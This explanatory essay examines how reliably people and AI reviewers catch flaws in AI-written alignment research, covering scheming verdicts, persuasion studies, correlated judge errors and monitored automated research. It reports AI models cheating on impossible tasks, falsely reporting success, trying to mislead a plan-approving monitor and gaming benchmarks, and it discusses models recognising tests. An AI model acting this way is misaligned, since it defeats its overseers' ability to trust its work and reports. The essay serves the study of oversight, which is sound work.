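The *BMJ*'s catch rates describe people reviewing other people's work. AI's mistakes seem to be harder to see than a human author's, which would make those rates too high for AI work. But people also seem able to check AI work in ways that they can't check a colleague's, which would make the rates too low.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

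Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next AI system safe. People would combine this research into an overall verdict, such as the probability that the next system is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, the verdict could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

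Some of this danger exists without AI, because people are bad at certain tasks, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI research would make it worse:

- Training rewards AI work for pleasing reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss.
- An AI may make mistakes that no human author would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
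- Agents built from the same model may repeat one mistake across many papers.
- AI can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- A solution may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all.

An invented example illustrates optimisation pressure. Suppose 100 works are flawed, 50 visibly and 50 in hidden ways. A reviewer catches 80% of the visibly flawed works (40) and 10% of those with hidden flaws (5). Of the 55 works that pass, 45 have hidden flaws, so a second review of the same kind catches only 23% of the 55.

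| Review | Flawed works it receives | Share with hidden flaws | Works caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50% | 45 | 45% |
| Second | 55 | 82% | 12.5 | 23% |
| Third | 42.5 | 95% | 5.7 | 13% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. A different kind of check that caught half of the hidden flaws would stop 22 or 23 works at the second stage, even if it missed every visible flaw.

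Training an AI on the accepted work shifts the mix in the same direction. Suppose the AI also produced 100 sound works, which the reviewer accepted, and then learned to produce work like everything the reviewer had accepted. The flawed share of its output would fall from 50% to 35%, and the flawed share of accepted work would fall from 35% to 30%. The reviewer's rejection rate would fall from 22.5% to 8%. Someone who watched only that rate would think flawed work had become almost two thirds rarer, when it had become less than a third rarer.

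In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after a model's training, which suggests that real training can do worse than this. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so the human records already include some optimisation pressure. But a scientist may submit a few papers a year, while an AI can go through thousands of rounds of training.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite companies' tests of AI models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could easily recognise both behaviours because they knew the tasks were impossible.

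### Strange mistakes and repeated ones

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". A model that saw the file name could recognise the test and behave well for that reason. A human researcher would probably not make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check the file names.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run, rather than inventions. A simple check that looks for each number somewhere in the agent's files therefore accepts almost all of them. Human authors also make this mistake, but a reviewer who is looking for invented data will miss it. A stricter program that traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe was usually right when it approved a claim, though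 it failed to approve many sound ones.

A mistake repeated across papers is dangerous even when each paper is reasonable. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI agents behave, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may never notice that they share an assumption. One reader of the paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008, when analysts relied on data from years in which house prices had only risen.

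### Science can try again, but a safety verdict may not

Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often judged badly and that science has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Such correction works well where ideas are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where replications exposed many false findings only years later.

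A wrong safety verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute, compares this with testing a drug. Testing the drug on patients is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients. A company that wants a more profitable AI can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from the losses, but nobody can test a safety method by releasing a misaligned superintelligence.

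Some readers thought this too gloomy. One was reassured that successive AI models differ only slightly. If that continues, developers could learn from each model's failures while they are still mild, though this would not help with a failure that appears only in a much more capable model. Another reader, who worked on verifying robots and similar machines, argued that engineers can measure how many relevant situations they have tested and turn each failure into a routine test. On this view, the part nobody can check is fairly narrow, mainly cases where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it. That may be right, but scheming is one of those cases, and the verdict in Bowkis and colleagues' plan is about scheming.

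### Can people simply trust AI work less?

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues was that people already discount work from sources they trust less. They know that much AI research is poor, even if they can't tell which parts, so it will change their minds less. A million AI papers might then influence them only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would be wasted research, and people would have less false confidence than Bowkis and colleagues fear.

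This is a sensible correction to the idea that people believe whatever they read. But discounting all work by the same amount can't separate good work from bad, and the amount has to be about right. It is also hard to keep discounting an argument while it is persuading you.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI has become. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

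The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A judge who accepts an argument because it is convincing is therefore relying on a quality that an AI can produce whether or not the argument is right.

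These participants were members of the public with about 14 minutes and little reason to check anything, so a careful reviewer should do better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so people may not automatically be more skeptical of a message when they know an AI wrote it.

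Presentation can sway AI reviewers too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on how the forger presented them. It also cites evidence that rewording a paper without altering its content can change the score an AI reviewer gives it.

### What people can demand from an AI

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and pressed for time, which partly explains why they catch so few errors. Developers can pay for much more checking of AI work, and can ask the AI for things that a human author would refuse or be unable to provide.

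An AI reviewer can examine material that people skip. Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers often don't have time to inspect code, and nearly three quarters of the papers in their study came with it. In one case, an AI reviewer found that a program for simulating molecules had no protection against a common numerical problem, and showed that the program crashed when the problem occurred.

AI reviewers can also review every submission, as they did in the main track of the AAAI-26 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinions, so it is much weaker evidence than a test with planted errors.

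The greatest advantage of reviewing AI work may be that an AI can leave a complete record of how it did the work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research projects from the hypothesis to the finished paper. Both tended to choose which experiments to report based on their results on the test data. This makes a method look better than it is, as selective reporting does in psychology, and a reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect it.

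Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether projects contained faults like this one. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the system's logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the same comparison.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that papers by all three AI agents it tested scored lower when the reviewer could compare them with the code and logs. A manual check confirmed that some results were fabricated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that automated checkers with access to the logs found nearly all planted cases in which an experiment had failed to run properly, but fewer cases in which a paper misdescribed its code.

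Human research seldom comes with such a record. The same survey cites a 2018 study in which researchers sought data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. An AI's computer experiments can also be easy to rerun, so a lucky result need not stand for years as it might in psychology. But rerunning the same code won't reveal a badly designed experiment, and experiments on cells or patients remain slow whether a human or an AI plans them.

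Logs are useful only as long as they show what really happened. If developers trained an AI to produce logs that auditors approve of, they would put optimisation pressure on the logs too.

### Do many AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Having ten models review a paper costs little, but their reviews are worth much less than ten independent ones if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

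Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which affects how they judge each other. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a version of the test with known answers.

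Statisticians can express the loss as a number of independent votes. If a panel has *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With no correlation this equals *k*, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

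The correct answers in that test were the majority opinions of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent on the sentence task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger gap in forecasting, where three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

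Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The table shows their results for 400 pairs of responses. The judges had to pick the better response in each pair, and the researchers knew the right choice.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
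| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three independent judges were each right 92% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The majority verdict of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Some of their shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a question whose listed answer was incorrect.

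The most accurate panel was also the least independent, so choosing judges for independence alone would be a mistake. Adding the small models to the leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, but this mixed panel was less accurate than the three best judges together. But on a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were weaker, the mixed panel did best.

These results seem to contradict Litvak's test, in which all the systems together found many more of the planted errors than the best one did. This is probably because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, while the panels had to vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Using many reviewers therefore helps most when one of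 them can find a flaw and somebody can then confirm it, as with a bug that crashes a program, and much less when the only way to settle a disagreement is to count votes.

### Automated researchers with hidden tests

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges on a small set of trusted examples, which would show how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Known answers can also help people judge research directly. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research under close supervision.

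The agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, they could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark entirely. The agents' top method for each behaviour also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over, as one would expect if they had learned to satisfy that test.

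Here too, people were judging work that was, by one measure, better than their own. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could revise their methods, which the people could not, and their best score came from roughly 150 attempts. But people could see that a method raised the hidden score without understanding why it worked.

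The supervision also covered how the agents worked. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and could not change the description later. One AI monitor read the code before it ran to check that the agent had not used forbidden data, and another compared the code with the description. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors search the full records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating.

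They found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent had submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

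The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Nobody planted cases of cheating to see how many the monitors would miss, so their catch rate is unknown. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, and the evidence on shared errors gives some reason to worry about using one model for all three. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

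Chen and colleagues present their project as safer than the automated research Bowkis and colleagues worry about, because it tests methods on benchmarks instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That is largely fair, although AI judges scored the results on some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research without a clear measure of success. An agent can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and they expect some dangerous failures to be too new or too rare to have one.
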